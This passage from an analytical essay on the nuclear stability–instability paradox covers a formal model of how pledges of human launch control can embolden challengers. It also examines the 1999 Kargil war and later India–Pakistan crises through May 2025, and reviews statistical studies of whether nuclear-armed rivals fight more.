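−20 × n/h + (1 − n/h) × (1 − p) × prize − 0.5/h

The terms are the expected loss from nuclear war, the expected gain from winning the prize, and the cost of the fighting. The defender's payoff has the same form, with p in place of 1 − p. A challenger that does not challenge gets 0, and so does a defender that gives way.

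Their first dispute is over a port worth 1 to the challenger and 2 to the defender. The defender would fight for it both before and after the pledge. Before the pledge, h is 4.1 and a war would have a 2.4% chance of turning nuclear. War is worth −0.49 + 0.49 − 0.12, or about −0.12, to the challenger, so the challenger does not attack. After the pledge, h is 4.05 and the chance of a war turning nuclear is 1.2%. War is now worth −0.25 + 0.49 − 0.12, or about +0.12, to the challenger, so it attacks. The pledge halves the chance that a war turns nuclear, but it also causes a war, so the overall nuclear risk in this dispute rises from zero to 1.2%.

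They also dispute a reef, which is worth 0.4 to the challenger and 1 to the defender. Before the pledge, fighting for the reef is worth −0.12 to the defender, so the defender would give way. The challenger knows this and takes the reef unopposed. The pledge lowers the nuclear risk, which raises the value of fighting to +0.12 for the defender, so the defender would now resist. Fighting is worth −0.17 to the challenger, so it leaves the reef alone.

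If they also dispute a province worth 2 to each, they go to war with or without the pledge, and the pledge makes that war less dangerous.

| Dispute | Before the pledge (n = 0.1) | After the pledge (n = 0.05) |
|---|---|---|
| Port | No challenge | War, with a 1.2% chance of turning nuclear |
| Reef | Challenger takes it unopposed | No challenge |
| Province | War, with a 2.4% chance of turning nuclear | War, with a 1.2% chance of turning nuclear |

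The pledge prevents a provocation over the reef but not a war, because without the pledge the defender would not have fought. More generally in Schram's model, a lower n makes both sides more willing to fight, so it can never make war less likely. It can only reduce how often a challenger takes something from a defender too frightened to resist. The pledge reduces nuclear risk only in disputes like the one over the province, where the two sides would have fought anyway.

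The port and the reef also follow the same pattern at different levels of risk. For the port, the defender gives way if n is above 0.175, deterrence works between 0.175 and 0.075, and war breaks out below 0.075. For the reef, the boundaries are 0.075 and 0.015, so if a further agreement cut n to 0.01, the challenger would attack the reef as well. To predict whether an agreement that lowers nuclear risk will embolden or restrain a challenger, one therefore needs to know how high the risk was before and how far it fell.

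With time, the defender could change its forces. Before the pledge, it needed a 40% chance of winning a conventional war to protect the port, and afterwards it needs 67%. For the reef, the requirement falls from 60% to 33%. A government that feared the pledge would embolden its rival could therefore strengthen its conventional forces where the stakes are high, though this costs money and the rival might do the same.

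Defenders would also differ over whether to sign a pledge of human control. An extension in Schram's appendix to *Conflicts that Leave Something to Chance* (2025) lets the defender choose the level of nuclear risk as well as its forces. The defender prefers the highest risk available when it needs to frighten the challenger, as with the port, and the lowest when its own fear is the problem, as with the reef. A government that relies on nuclear danger to protect something valuable therefore has a reason to refuse the pledge, or to sign it and leave its meaning vague.

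The numbers are illustrative. A nuclear loss only 20 times the port's value to the challenger is unrealistically small. But the choices depend on the product of n and the loss, so multiplying the loss by a thousand and dividing n by a thousand leaves them unchanged. The chance that a war over the port turns nuclear after the pledge is then about 1 in 80,000.

A more serious problem is that both governments in the model know n. Real governments can only guess at it, and a pledge may change their guess more than it changes the risk. Suppose both believe that n has fallen to 0.05 when it is still 0.1. The challenger attacks the port, expecting a 1.2% chance of nuclear war, when the actual chance is 2.4%. It would not have attacked if it had known the true value of n.

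The model also includes no decisions after fighting starts. In a real war, frightened leaders may stop early or keep their forces away from the other side's nuclear bases. If a pledge makes them less careful, n will fall by less.

### The break-even rule

The danger of nuclear war between two rivals is roughly the number of conflicts between them multiplied by the chance that each turns nuclear. If an agreement halves that chance but conflicts become twice as frequent, the danger is unchanged. For example, ten conflicts with a 2% chance each carry the same expected number of nuclear wars as twenty with a 1% chance each.

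Smaller reductions are much easier to cancel. An agreement that cuts the chance by 10% loses its benefit if conflicts become about 11% more frequent, whereas one that cuts it by 90% still helps until conflicts are ten times as frequent. This matters for pledges of human control, because automated launch may account for only a small part of n. Leaders who judge the change correctly should feel only slightly safer after such a pledge. But if leaders believe the danger has halved when it has fallen by only 10%, and conflicts double as a result, overall nuclear risk rises by 80%.

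The rule assumes that the additional conflicts are as dangerous as the existing ones. If they are larger, as Powell's model suggests they might be, a smaller increase in their number would cancel the benefit. If they are minor clashes, it would take more of them. Suppose the agreement halves the chance for existing kinds of conflict, and the chance for each new clash is half of that reduced figure. The total number of conflicts would then have to triple to cancel the benefit.

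The rule also covers only nuclear war. If an agreement doubles the number of conflicts and halves the nuclear risk of each one, the overall nuclear risk stays the same, but the agreement still does harm because twice as many conventional conflicts are killing people.

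## Kargil 1999 and later fighting between India and Pakistan

In its standard form, the paradox describes a strong challenger that attacks once nuclear war seems less likely. India and Pakistan are a difficult case because Pakistan, which wants to move the border, is the weaker country. Both claim Kashmir, a mostly Muslim territory whose Hindu ruler joined it to India in 1947. A military boundary called the Line of Control divides Kashmir. India would accept this line as a permanent border, but Pakistan wants more of the territory. The two countries fought over Kashmir in 1947–48 and 1965, when neither had nuclear weapons, and again near the town of Kargil in 1999, a year after both had tested them.

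### From the nuclear tests to the withdrawal

India carried out five nuclear tests on 11 and 13 May 1998, and Pakistan carried out six later that month. The tests made public a capability that both governments had taken into account for about a decade. Kapur dates this capability to the late 1980s, when each country could probably have assembled a weapon at short notice. In February 1999 the two prime ministers, Atal Bihari Vajpayee and Nawaz Sharif, signed the Lahore Declaration, promising to prevent both nuclear and conventional conflict. The political scientist Sumit Ganguly, in *Nuclear Stability in South Asia*, reports that the Indian government thought relations were improving and lowered the alert level of its forces along the border and the Line of Control.

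Early in 1999, Pakistani soldiers crossed the Line of Control and occupied mountain positions 8 to 12 kilometres inside the Indian side, along a front of about 150 kilometres. From there they could threaten the road between Kargil and Leh, which carried supplies for Indian troops on the disputed Siachen Glacier. The main force came from the Pakistani army's Northern Light Infantry, though Pakistan said the intruders were Kashmiri fighters acting on their own. The government later admitted its troops had crossed, but said they did so only after the fighting had begun.

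India learned only gradually how large the incursion was. Two local informants reported intruders, and a patrol that went to check on 5 May disappeared. The brigade commander first counted at least 100 men, then about 800, and by the end of May the army knew there were considerably more. Infantry attacks up steep slopes failed with heavy losses, and on 26 May the air force began bombing.

The Indian government ordered its pilots not to cross the Line of Control, even though this left them more exposed to ground fire. It also held back two reserve strike corps that stood ready further south, in Punjab. In 1965, by contrast, India sent its army into Pakistani Punjab within a week of the start of the war, as far as the outskirts of Lahore.

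On 31 May 1999 Pakistan's foreign secretary, Shamshad Ahmad, told a newspaper that his country would not hesitate to use "any weapon in our arsenal to defend our territorial integrity". Most observers took this as a veiled nuclear threat. Read literally, it applied to an Indian attack on Pakistani territory, which India was avoiding, and not to the recapture of the heights.

By mid-June Indian troops had retaken key positions, and by late July India had raised its strength in the sector from fewer than 10 infantry battalions to more than 50. The United States mainly pressured Pakistan. General Anthony Zinni, who commanded American forces in the region, told Sharif in late June to end the operation. Sharif flew to Washington on 4 July hoping to save face, but President Clinton insisted on an unconditional withdrawal and offered only to take a "personal interest" in talks on Kashmir. Sharif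 announced the withdrawal on television on 12 July. The first intruders left within two days, and the war was practically over by the middle of the month.

The number of dead is still in dispute. India's official count is 527 soldiers. Pakistan could not easily publish a figure while it denied that its army had taken part. In 2010 the army listed 453 dead, but Sharif has put the losses in the thousands. This uncertainty affects how scholars classify the fighting. Kapur and Ganguly both call it a war on the grounds that it caused at least 1,000 battle deaths, the usual threshold in political science, but the two official counts add up to 980.

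### What each side believed about nuclear risk

Pakistan's planning papers are not public, so most of what outsiders know about its thinking comes from people recalling it later. Kapur interviewed several of them in 2004. Benazir Bhutto, who was prime minister when Pakistan began backing an insurgency in Indian Kashmir in 1989, said that top army officers were convinced India "could not resort to conventional war" in reply, "because we had nuclear deterrence". Jalil Jilani, a senior foreign ministry official, said that after the tests Pakistan felt "much less threatened" by India's conventional forces. He said India's possible responses at Kargil were limited because a conventional conflict could always "get out of hand".

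Neither of them planned the Kargil operation. Bhutto was out of office in 1999 and was describing the situation ten years earlier. Jilani was a diplomat speaking five years after the event, and may have made the policy sound more deliberate than it was. General Pervez Musharraf, who commanded the army at the time, would have known more. In his memoir he claims the operation was meant to plug gaps along the line against Indian incursions, but Ganguly dismisses the book as an attempt to clear himself of blame. The interviews are decent evidence of how Pakistani officials generally thought about the bomb, but weaker evidence of why a few generals approved this operation.

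India's restraint is well documented, but the reasons for it are not. Ganguly infers by elimination that India feared nuclear escalation, but concedes that no conclusive public statement confirms this. Ganguly rules out world opinion because the Indian public was angry, an election was approaching, and the government had already defied world opinion by testing nuclear weapons. Ganguly also rules out American pressure, because the fighting went on for weeks after Washington intervened. Gerchicoff (2013), in *Restraining Kargil*, also finds nuclear deterrence the most compelling explanation for the absence of full-scale war.

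This argument by elimination leaves out the simplest alternative, which is that from mid-June India was winning without crossing the Line of Control and so had less and less need for a wider war. Staying on its own side also kept the United States focused on making Pakistan leave. American diplomacy did not stop the war quickly, but India may still have valued American support enough to stay behind the line. Kapur has slightly more direct evidence. Drawing partly on an interview with General V.P. Malik, India's army chief during the war, he concludes that concern about a Pakistani nuclear response caused India's caution "at least in part", which is probably about right.

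### Why Pakistan went into Kargil

Most scholars who wrote about Kargil in the following years treated it as a straightforward example of the paradox, in which nuclear weapons had made a major war so unlikely that a small one looked safe. Ganguly wrote in 2002 that the war "conformed closely" to what the paradox predicts. But Kapur noticed that these scholars disagreed about how the paradox worked. The political scientists Kenneth Waltz and Scott Sagan pointed to confidence that fighting could not reach the nuclear level, while others, including Ganguly, pointed to fear that it might.

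Kapur tried to settle this by looking at the military balance. Pakistan could match or even outnumber Indian forces near the border at the start of a war, but India could bring in more troops. India would have about 25 divisions to Pakistan's 21 after three weeks, and 28 to 21 after six. Over several months, it could cut Pakistan's main lines of communication and capture important territory. Pakistan was therefore in the position of the weak Orsa. Kapur concludes that Pakistan relied on the danger of nuclear war both to deter a full-scale Indian response and to alarm foreign governments into mediating over Kashmir.

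He acknowledges that his account also requires some stability. The risk that a small incursion would lead immediately to nuclear use had to be low enough for Pakistan to dare to try one, while the risk that a full-scale Indian invasion would lead to nuclear use had to be high enough to frighten India. The standard reading describes the first risk well but leaves out the second.

The distinction matters for arms control. Kapur expects arms control to make Pakistan more cautious, which holds if a measure lowers the risk that a full-scale war turns nuclear. A measure that only made nuclear use less likely in a small clash would leave Pakistan's protection in place and make incursions safer.

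Ganguly's reply to Kapur is partly about Pakistan's motives. Pakistan went to war over Kashmir in 1947 and 1965, before it had nuclear weapons. It became bolder in the 1990s as its nuclear capability grew, but other things changed at about the same time. The end of the war against the Soviet Union in Afghanistan freed military resources for use in Kashmir, and years of Indian misrule had set off an uprising there that Pakistan could exploit. Ganguly accepts that the bomb "may well have emboldened" Pakistani leaders but doubts that anyone can separate its effect from those of the other changes.

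This objection is stronger against Kapur's account of the insurgency than against his account of Kargil. Pakistan had supported militants throughout the 1990s, and for most of that time it had the resources to do so and the uprising was under way. Sending regular soldiers to seize and hold Indian-controlled ground was a new step, and it came within a year of the tests.

Ganguly also replies that deterrence worked, since neither crisis after the tests became a full-scale war. The Foreign Policy Research Institute's *India, Pakistan, and the Bomb* page, which introduces a book in which he and Kapur debate each other, describes his approach as "outcome-based". The two disagree less about what happened at Kargil. Ganguly thinks fear of nuclear escalation kept India from crossing the Line of Control, and Kapur thinks Pakistan counted on that fear. Ganguly calls the result stability because the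 war stayed small, while Kapur calls it instability because only a real danger of escalation would have restrained India.

Kargil can also be explained less by nuclear weapons than by the decisions of a few officers. The idea of seizing the heights predated the nuclear tests. Bhutto said Musharraf had shown her a similar plan in the mid-1990s and she had rejected it. In 1999 a handful of generals prepared the operation in secret. Ganguly thinks Sharif had some idea of it but may not have understood its scale, and a former deputy head of Pakistan's main intelligence agency said in 2008 that nobody had fully briefed Sharif on the likely consequences.

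Because so few people were involved, bad assumptions went unchallenged. Tellis, Fair and Medby, who studied the lessons both countries drew from the war, found that Pakistan had not expected other governments to oppose its attempt to change the status quo so strongly. Pakistan lost hundreds of soldiers and became isolated, and the quarrel between Sharif and the army contributed to a coup that October.

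Misjudgement explains why the generals chose a plan that failed, but not why they expected India to hold back. The earlier plan dates from the mid-1990s, before the tests but after the late 1980s, when Pakistan could already have assembled a bomb. Its date is therefore evidence against the claim that the tests caused Kargil, but little evidence of whether nuclear weapons did. The fact that one government rejected the plan and another went ahead is also weak evidence that the tests mattered, because Musharraf became army chief between the two decisions, in October 1998.

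Records of the planning meetings would be the most useful evidence for deciding between these explanations. They would support the standard reading if the generals wrote that they could risk a conventional war because neither side would ever use nuclear weapons, and Kapur's if they wrote that India would not dare to widen the war. If the generals discussed the Siachen supply road and the flagging insurgency but hardly mentioned nuclear weapons, older motives or misjudgement would look more likely. Comparing these records with the plan Bhutto saw would also help, especially if the planners mentioned India's fear of nuclear war only after the tests. Indian cabinet records would show whether that fear was real, though Pakistan could have counted on it either way.

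Kapur's account fits the current evidence better than the standard one because it agrees with what Pakistani officials said and explains why the weaker country attacked. It is still unknown whether the generals would have gone ahead without nuclear weapons.

### The crises after Kargil

Every later crisis began with a militant attack that India blamed on groups based in Pakistan. India's responses became more forceful over time, though not steadily.

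| Crisis | Militant attack | Force between the two states | Where it stopped |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2001–02 | Indian parliament, then an army camp at Kaluchak | Indian mobilisation of about 500,000 troops | India withdrew without attacking |
| 2008 | Mumbai | None | Diplomatic measures |
| 2016 | Army camp at Uri | Indian ground raids | Close to the Line of Control |
| 2019 | Paramilitary convoy at Pulwama | Air strikes by both sides | After one exchange |
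| 2025 | Tourists at Pahalgam | Missiles, drones and artillery | Ceasefire after four days |

Indian leaders were less worried about nuclear war after Kargil. General Malik told Kapur that "Kargil showed the way", because if Pakistan could fight a limited war without nuclear escalation, India could too. George Fernandes, defence minister during the war, reasoned that a nuclear exchange would kill part of India's population but might wipe out Pakistan completely, so Pakistan would not start one. India began to threaten limited war if attacks from Pakistan continued.

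India tested this policy after gunmen attacked the parliament in Delhi on 13 December 2001. It massed troops along the border in its largest ever mobilisation and demanded that Pakistan hand over twenty wanted men and stop militants from crossing into Indian Kashmir. In January the Indian army chief warned that any country "mad enough" to start a nuclear attack on India would face severe punishment. Musharraf, by then Pakistan's ruler, banned two militant groups. On 14 May 2002 militants killed more than 30 people at Kaluchak, most of them relatives of soldiers, and Vajpayee called for a "decisive fight". India moved fighter squadrons and warships forward but never attacked, and began to withdraw in October.

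Ganguly again credits nuclear deterrence for India's restraint. India lacked some of the equipment for quick raids on training camps, but by May it had the forces in place for a larger war and chose not to fight one. Kapur gives nuclear risk as one of several reasons. India had also lost surprise, and a war would have been costly even without nuclear weapons and would have angered the United States, which needed Pakistan's help in Afghanistan. The threat seems to have achieved something, since India recorded about 11% fewer militant incidents in Jammu and Kashmir in 2002 than in 2001, but Pakistan never handed over the twenty men.

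In November 2008 ten gunmen from Lashkar-e-Taiba, a militant group based in Pakistan, killed 166 people in Mumbai. India did not respond with force. It gave Pakistan what it said was evidence of the group's guilt, and former Indian officials still cite Pakistan's failure to act on it as a reason to refuse joint investigations. Krepon wrote in his Arms Control Wonk essay that the Cold War theorists of the paradox "never made the acquaintance" of Lashkar-e-Taiba. They were thinking of governments that weigh nuclear risk before they act. A militant group may not care about that risk, and Ganguly doubts that Pakistan could control every group it had armed. An attack like the one on Mumbai is therefore weak evidence that nuclear weapons emboldened Pakistan, unless someone can show that Pakistani officials ordered or approved it.

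India first answered such an attack openly with force in 2016. After militants killed 19 soldiers at Uri, it sent troops on short raids across the Line of Control. In February 2019 a bombing at Pulwama killed 40 paramilitary police, and Indian aircraft then struck a site near Balakot, inside Pakistan itself. Pakistan replied with air strikes, shot down an Indian jet and soon returned the captured pilot. The two countries had used air power against each other's territory for the first time since 1971, but neither had deliberately hit important military bases.

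### The four days of May 2025

On 22 April 2025, gunmen killed 26 people, most of them tourists, at Pahalgam in Indian Kashmir. India blamed Pakistan, which denied involvement and called the attack a false flag operation. India also suspended the Indus Waters Treaty, which had remained in force through every crisis since 1960.

India attacked on 7 May, hitting nine sites it described as terrorist infrastructure. According to the Stimson Center's *Four Days in May* (2025), India used cruise missiles against Pakistan for the first time and chose two targets deep in Pakistani Punjab that people had thought too sensitive to strike. It avoided military targets and called the operation "non-escalatory". Pakistan shot down several Indian aircraft. It claimed six, and evidence supports up to four. The crisis could have ended there, with each side able to point to a success.

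India said that Pakistan sent waves of drones against Indian bases and cities over the next two nights, which Pakistan denied. India then sent drones against air-defence radars, including one in Lahore, and called this a response in kind. Each government could believe it was only responding to the other, but the Indian strikes looked like new aggression to Pakistanis because their government had told them there had been no drone attack.

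The heaviest fighting came on the night of 9–10 May. India struck at least eleven military sites, mainly air bases and radars, and Pakistan fired conventionally armed ballistic missiles at India for the first time. India's targets included the Nur Khan air base near Islamabad, a little over a kilometre from the offices of the organisation that plans Pakistan's use of nuclear weapons. On the morning of 10 May the Pakistani military announced a meeting of the National Command Authority, which makes nuclear decisions. Three hours later the defence minister said no meeting had been scheduled.

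American officials were already alarmed before that night. Vice President JD Vance had called the conflict "fundamentally none of our business" on 8 May. The next day, after worrying intelligence arrived whose content is still not public, he telephoned Prime Minister Narendra Modi to warn of dramatic escalation. Secretary of State Marco Rubio then passed messages between the two sides, and their military operations chiefs agreed on a ceasefire by hotline on the afternoon of 10 May. The ceasefire broke down within hours, but an uneasy truce followed (Grare, 2025, *The May 2025 India-Pakistan Conflict*).

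The severity of the May 2025 conflict depends on the measure. Kimball and Liang (2025), in *Ceasefire Halts India, Pakistan Missile Exchange*, call it the worst direct violence between the two countries since Kargil. McClafferty (2026), in *Unpacking the May 2025 India-Pakistan Crisis*, calls it their most severe confrontation since 1971. Fewer than 200 people appear to have died, far fewer than at Kargil, but the two sides hit targets across much of both countries, whereas in 1999 they fought over one strip of mountains.

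Both sides also kept to some limits. The Stimson Center found no evidence that piloted aircraft entered the other country's airspace, and no reports that ground forces exchanged fire along the border south of Kashmir. India did not mobilise its army for an invasion.

### Whether India's strikes support the paradox

India's recent strikes fit the standard paradox better than Kargil does. India has the stronger conventional forces, and it used more force after its leaders came to believe that a limited war would not turn nuclear. After the ceasefire, Modi said that India would no longer tolerate "nuclear blackmail" and would strike militants sheltering behind it.

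McClafferty, who interviewed 30 experts and former officials from both countries, reaches a similar conclusion about the 2025 crisis. She uses Mark Bell and Julia Macdonald's scheme, which sorts nuclear crises by how strong the incentives are to use nuclear weapons first and how well leaders can control escalation. The paradox applies when incentives are weak and control is good. McClafferty finds that both governments thought they were in that position and therefore took greater conventional risks. Her interviews show what people close to policy believed after the crisis, which may differ from what the decision-makers believed during it.

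Many Pakistani experts reject this description. Pakistan's nuclear policy aims to deter all Indian conventional attacks by making any large one seem likely to turn nuclear. These experts argue that the policy worked in 2025, because Pakistan hit back and India gained little.

The idea that Pakistan's protection is weakening is consistent with the paradox here, because both effects follow from India's belief that nuclear war has become less likely. Kapur's argument implies that Pakistan should have become more careful as its protection weakened. Violence in Kashmir did decline after 2002, but the attacks at Mumbai, Uri, Pulwama and Pahalgam followed. These attacks count against the prediction only if Pakistan directed them or could have stopped them, and there is little public evidence linking Pakistan to the group behind the Pahalgam attack.

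India may also have become bolder for reasons largely unrelated to nuclear risk. According to the Stimson Center, the two sides used several weapons in 2025 that neither had possessed in 2019. Long-range missiles and drones let a government hit distant targets without risking pilots over enemy territory, which makes an attack more attractive even if the government's estimate of nuclear danger stays the same. Modi's government, in office since 2014, has also answered each major attack in Kashmir with force, whereas its predecessor did not retaliate for the Mumbai attacks. Showing that nuclear confidence made the difference would require Indian records of officials approving a target they had earlier ruled out as too likely to provoke nuclear use.

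Pakistan's nuclear weapons no longer prevent Indian missile strikes on its air bases, but India still avoids a ground invasion, which McClafferty identifies as one of Pakistan's nuclear red lines. The nuclear risk is less clear for attacks short of an invasion, such as the strike on Nur Khan air base. One former Indian officer told McClafferty that hitting a target so close to a nuclear site was "in a sense a message" that India could reach anywhere in Pakistan. Others insisted that the strike had nothing to do with nuclear facilities. Pakistani commanders could have seen it as preparation for an attack on their nuclear command.

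Both governments now have reason to think they can manage such risks, since each believes it controlled the escalation in 2025. An interviewee told McClafferty that the next confrontation "will not start from zero" but from where the last one ended. Pervaiz (2026), in *One Year After Pahalgam*, argues that the two countries' conflicting accounts of the crisis will influence the next one.

Confidence that limited war is safe rests on very few cases. If each of the six crises from Kargil to 2025 had carried a 10% chance of nuclear use, the chance of avoiding it in all six would still have been about 53%. A government that takes this record as proof of safety could badly underestimate the danger, and nothing that has happened so far would have revealed the mistake.

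## Statistical studies and cases outside South Asia

Six crises between the same two countries provide little evidence of how nuclear-armed rivals behave in general, so political scientists have compared many pairs of countries over many years. They usually count in pair-years, so that France and Britain in 1970 are one observation and the same two countries in 1971 are another. Most of these studies measure conflict by militarised disputes, which include threats, displays of force, uses of force and wars. Nearly all of them test whether having nuclear weapons makes countries fight more, whereas the standard paradox is about how stable the nuclear balance is.

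### Whether nuclear-armed pairs fight more

*Evaluating the Nuclear Peace Hypothesis* (Rauchhaus 2009) is the best-known statistical support for the paradox. Rauchhaus compared all pairs of countries, about 455,000 pair-years. When both countries had nuclear weapons, war was far less likely but low-level disputes were more likely. When only one had them, both wars and disputes were more likely.

Six years later, Bell and Miller (2015) reexamined the question in *Questioning the Effect of Nuclear Weapons on Conflict*, using methods they considered more appropriate, and found that most of these results no longer held.

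| Pair, compared with non-nuclear pairs | Rauchhaus | Bell and Miller |
|---|---|---|
| Both nuclear: war | Far less likely | No significant difference |
| Both nuclear: low-level conflict | More likely | No significant difference |
| One nuclear: war | More likely | No significant difference |
| One nuclear: low-level conflict | More likely | More likely |

The first two rows correspond to the two halves of the paradox, and Bell and Miller overturned the evidence for both. They found no effect in the data when both rivals have nuclear weapons, though this does not prove that none exists. They argue that the result that survived arises because states expand their interests once they acquire nuclear weapons and so have more to dispute, not because they feel safe.

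The finding that nuclear pairs are less likely to fight wars was always weak because it depended on data with no wars between such pairs. Bell and Miller report that earlier work implied nuclear pairs were some 2.7 million times less likely to fight wars. According to Beiser-McGrath's *Separation and Rare Events* (2020), the data behind this comparison, from Rauchhaus, contain 62 wars in about 454,800 other pair-years and none in 805 nuclear pair-years. When one group has no wars, an ordinary regression can produce an arbitrarily large estimate of the effect, which is probably how a figure in the millions arose.

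Firth's method, a common correction for this problem, creates the opposite problem. In the simplest case, it amounts to adding half an observation to each cell of the table. Nuclear pairs fought no wars in 806 pair-years, so the correction gives them half a war. That is a higher rate than 62 wars in 454,800 pair-years, so the corrected figures make nuclear pairs look several times more likely to go to war.

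Neither estimate is very informative. At the rate for all other pairs, 805 pair-years would produce about 0.1 wars, so zero wars would be likely even if nuclear weapons made no difference. Reclassifying a single conflict could also reverse the result. The data do not count Kargil as a war between nuclear states. Counting it would give one war in 805 pair-years, about nine times the rate for other pairs, and whether it qualifies depends on a disputed death toll.

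Low-level disputes are much more common than wars, so Bell and Miller's finding about them is more informative. But it may depend on their decision to control for previous conflict, which Bailo and Goldsmith note. This sensibly allows for rivals such as India and Pakistan, which fought long before either had a bomb. If nuclear weapons caused some of the previous conflict, however, controlling for it hides part of their effect.

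Kyungwon Suh has since challenged Bell and Miller's own surviving result. In *Does the Bomb Really Embolden*, a re-analysis, Suh attributes it to including every pair of countries and using regressions that treat those pairs as basically alike. With methods that allow for differences between pairs, the emboldening effect is much less robust. In *Revisiting the Emboldening Power of Nuclear Weapons*, Suh summarises the finding that nuclear-armed states are on average no more likely than others to start militarised disputes and are less likely to be involved in them. Suh adds that this average does not rule out nuclear weapons emboldening particular states.

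### Choosing a fair comparison

Most pairs of countries have neither a reason nor the means to fight each other. Bailo and Goldsmith point out that Rauchhaus's analysis gives Botswana and Costa Rica the same weight as India and Pakistan. Including thousands of such pairs makes the non-nuclear world look very peaceful, so any group that contains serious rivals will look violent by comparison.

Their own figures for 1954 to 2010 illustrate the problem. On their scale of conflict intensity, nuclear pairs averaged 0.25 and non-nuclear pairs 0.01. Yet 25 of the 44 nuclear pairs had no conflict, and five pairs account for roughly 85% of the total: India–Pakistan, US–China, US–Russia, China–Russia and US–Pakistan. Averages for nuclear pairs therefore mostly reflect a handful of rivalries, most of which began before both sides had nuclear weapons.

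Bailo and Goldsmith tried to build a better comparison for three rivalries. For India and Pakistan, they combined several rivalries in which at most one side had nuclear weapons, weighting them to best match the pair's record before 1990, the year they treat Pakistan as becoming a nuclear power. The weights were 57% Egypt–Israel, 32% Greece–Turkey and 11% Nicaragua–Costa Rica, with a trace of Chile–Argentina. After 1990, conflict between India and Pakistan rose sharply, while conflict in the weighted combination changed little.

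The other two rivalries did not follow this pattern. Conflict between China and India stayed close to the artificial pair's level after India acquired nuclear weapons in 1988. Conflict between North Korea and the United States was below its artificial pair's level after 2006. Only one of the three cases therefore fitted the general form of the paradox, and Bailo and Goldsmith suspect that scholars had paid that case so much attention because it seemed to fit.

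The method is especially weak in the Indian case because it cannot separate the effects of Pakistan's bomb from those of the uprising in Kashmir, which began at almost the same time. The scale also gives every conflict with at least 1,000 deaths the same fatality score, so the wars of 1965 and 1971 add no more to the average than Kargil does, though both killed more people.

The North Korean result is weaker still because the data cover only four years after 2006. In one of those years, 2010, North Korea almost certainly sank the South Korean warship *Cheonan*, killing 46 sailors. Because the sailors were South Korean, their deaths do not count as casualties in the American–North Korean pair. The measure therefore largely misses provocations against a rival's ally, which a state might choose precisely when it feels protected from the rival itself.

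Atwell and Logan (2026), in *Shadow Wars in the Shadow of the Bomb*, argue that results have been mixed because researchers overlooked indirect conflict, in which rivals fight through others. After adding an indicator for indirect conflict, they find that it is significantly more likely between two states that both have nuclear weapons. This finding fits the broad version of the paradox, which includes proxy wars, better than Snyder's original argument about conventional war. But it is hard to attribute the pattern to nuclear weapons, because the United States and the Soviet Union had the money, allies and ideological motive to back opposite sides in foreign wars and would probably have done so without them.

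### The test of stability itself

Kroenig and Trager come closest to testing the standard claim, because they compare nuclear pairs with one another. Their sample covers 624 pair-years and 46 disputes from 1950 to 1992. Their numbers are provisional, because the study is an October 2015 draft marked not for citation without permission and does not appear to have been published in a journal.

The main measure counts a pair of states as stable if each can deliver nuclear weapons to the other's homeland. Stable pairs had a dispute in 32 of 306 pair-years (10%), and unstable pairs in 14 of 318 (4%). With controls for distance, trade, democracy and national capabilities, moving from instability to stability was associated with a 952% rise in the probability of a dispute.

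That percentage corresponds to a small absolute increase. For a pair that is average in every other respect, the estimated chance of a dispute in a given year rises from about 0.05% to about 0.5%, or roughly one extra dispute every 220 years. The estimates are also very imprecise. The 95% range runs from almost zero to 3.4% for the stable pair and from almost zero to 0.4% for the unstable pair. The regression is much stronger evidence for the direction of the effect than for its size.

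The measure of stability is a bigger problem, because it depends on whether weapons can reach the enemy and ignores whether they would survive an attack. Kroenig and Trager date the Soviet ability to reach the United States to 1956, so they treat the American–Soviet balance as stable from then on, even though Wohlstetter was warning in 1958 that American bombers might not survive a surprise attack. The Cuban missile crisis of 1962 therefore counts as evidence that stability encourages disputes, although it frightened both governments more than any other dispute.

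A stricter version also treats a pair as unstable when one side holds at least 75% of the two arsenals' warheads. This made the estimated effect about half as strong on the regression's scale, but it was still statistically significant. A third version scores stability from 0 to 5, with higher scores for larger and more varied arsenals. It also gave a positive result, but it does not separate the claim about stability from the claim that bigger arsenals embolden their owners.

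Reach may also be a proxy for other sources of conflict, since countries whose missiles can hit distant capitals tend to have large navies and interests in many regions, and so more occasions to clash. Israel and China fall in the unstable group because Israel had no weapon that could reach China, but they also had little to fight about. The controls for distance and capabilities remove some of this difference. Including close allies such as Britain and France in the stable group has the opposite effect.

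Cause and effect could also run in reverse, since governments that expect trouble with a nuclear rival have good reason to build forces that can reach it. In the first of two checks for this, Kroenig and Trager estimated how likely each pair was to become stable, given the two countries' overall capabilities, and added that estimate to the regression. The effect of stability shrank to roughly 400% but remained significant. This is only partly reassuring, because a country's size and wealth are poor guides to whether it expects a fight.

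The second check excludes the two main nuclear rivalries, the United States with the Soviet Union and India with Pakistan. Stability was still linked to more disputes, which suggests that the result does not depend only on these two rivalries. However, the draft's table lists the same 624 observations as for the full sample, which cannot be right if 43 years of American–Soviet relations were removed. The result may hold after the error is corrected, but it is not reliable until then.

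Better methods could fix some of these faults but not the shortage of cases. Nine states had nuclear weapons at some point in the period, so there were at most 36 pairs, and observations of the same pair in successive years are hardly independent. Higgins and colleagues, in *Survivability Not Superiority*, faced the same shortage when they rechecked Kroenig's finding that states with larger nuclear arsenals tend to win crises. The finding was no longer statistically significant once they calculated the uncertainty correctly, without changing any judgement about the cases. They conclude that firm inference from such rare events is extremely difficult and may be impossible.

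Counting disputes also doesn't show how serious each one was. A threat and a war both count as one dispute, and Bailo and Goldsmith note that a "display" of force can be a major mobilisation while a "use" of force can be a minor skirmish. If Powell is right that stability brings fewer but larger clashes, a count would miss the increase in size.

### Different crises may follow different rules

In 2019, Mark Bell, who co-wrote the 2015 re-analysis, and Julia Macdonald offered another explanation for the mixed findings. They argue that crises work in several ways, but researchers have been looking for a single logic. In their scheme, which McClafferty later borrowed, a vulnerable arsenal on either side strengthens the incentive to use nuclear weapons first, while firm command over those weapons, clear red lines and reliable communication help leaders control escalation.

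| | Leaders can control escalation | Leaders have poor control |
|---|---|---|
| **Weak incentive to use nuclear weapons first** | Stability–instability (Doklam, 2017) | Brinkmanship (Cuba, 1962) |
| **Strong incentive to use nuclear weapons first** | Staircase (Kargil, 1999) | Firestorm (a future US–North Korea crisis) |

In a "staircase" crisis, leaders may climb to nuclear use one deliberate step at a time. In a "brinkmanship" crisis, as Schelling described, events may escape leaders' control. A "firestorm" crisis combines both dangers. Nuclear war is least likely in a "stability–instability" crisis, so Bell and Macdonald expect leaders to enter these fairly often and over minor interests, but to risk a firestorm only over vital ones. A study that pools all four types could find a positive effect, a negative one or none, depending on the mix of crises.

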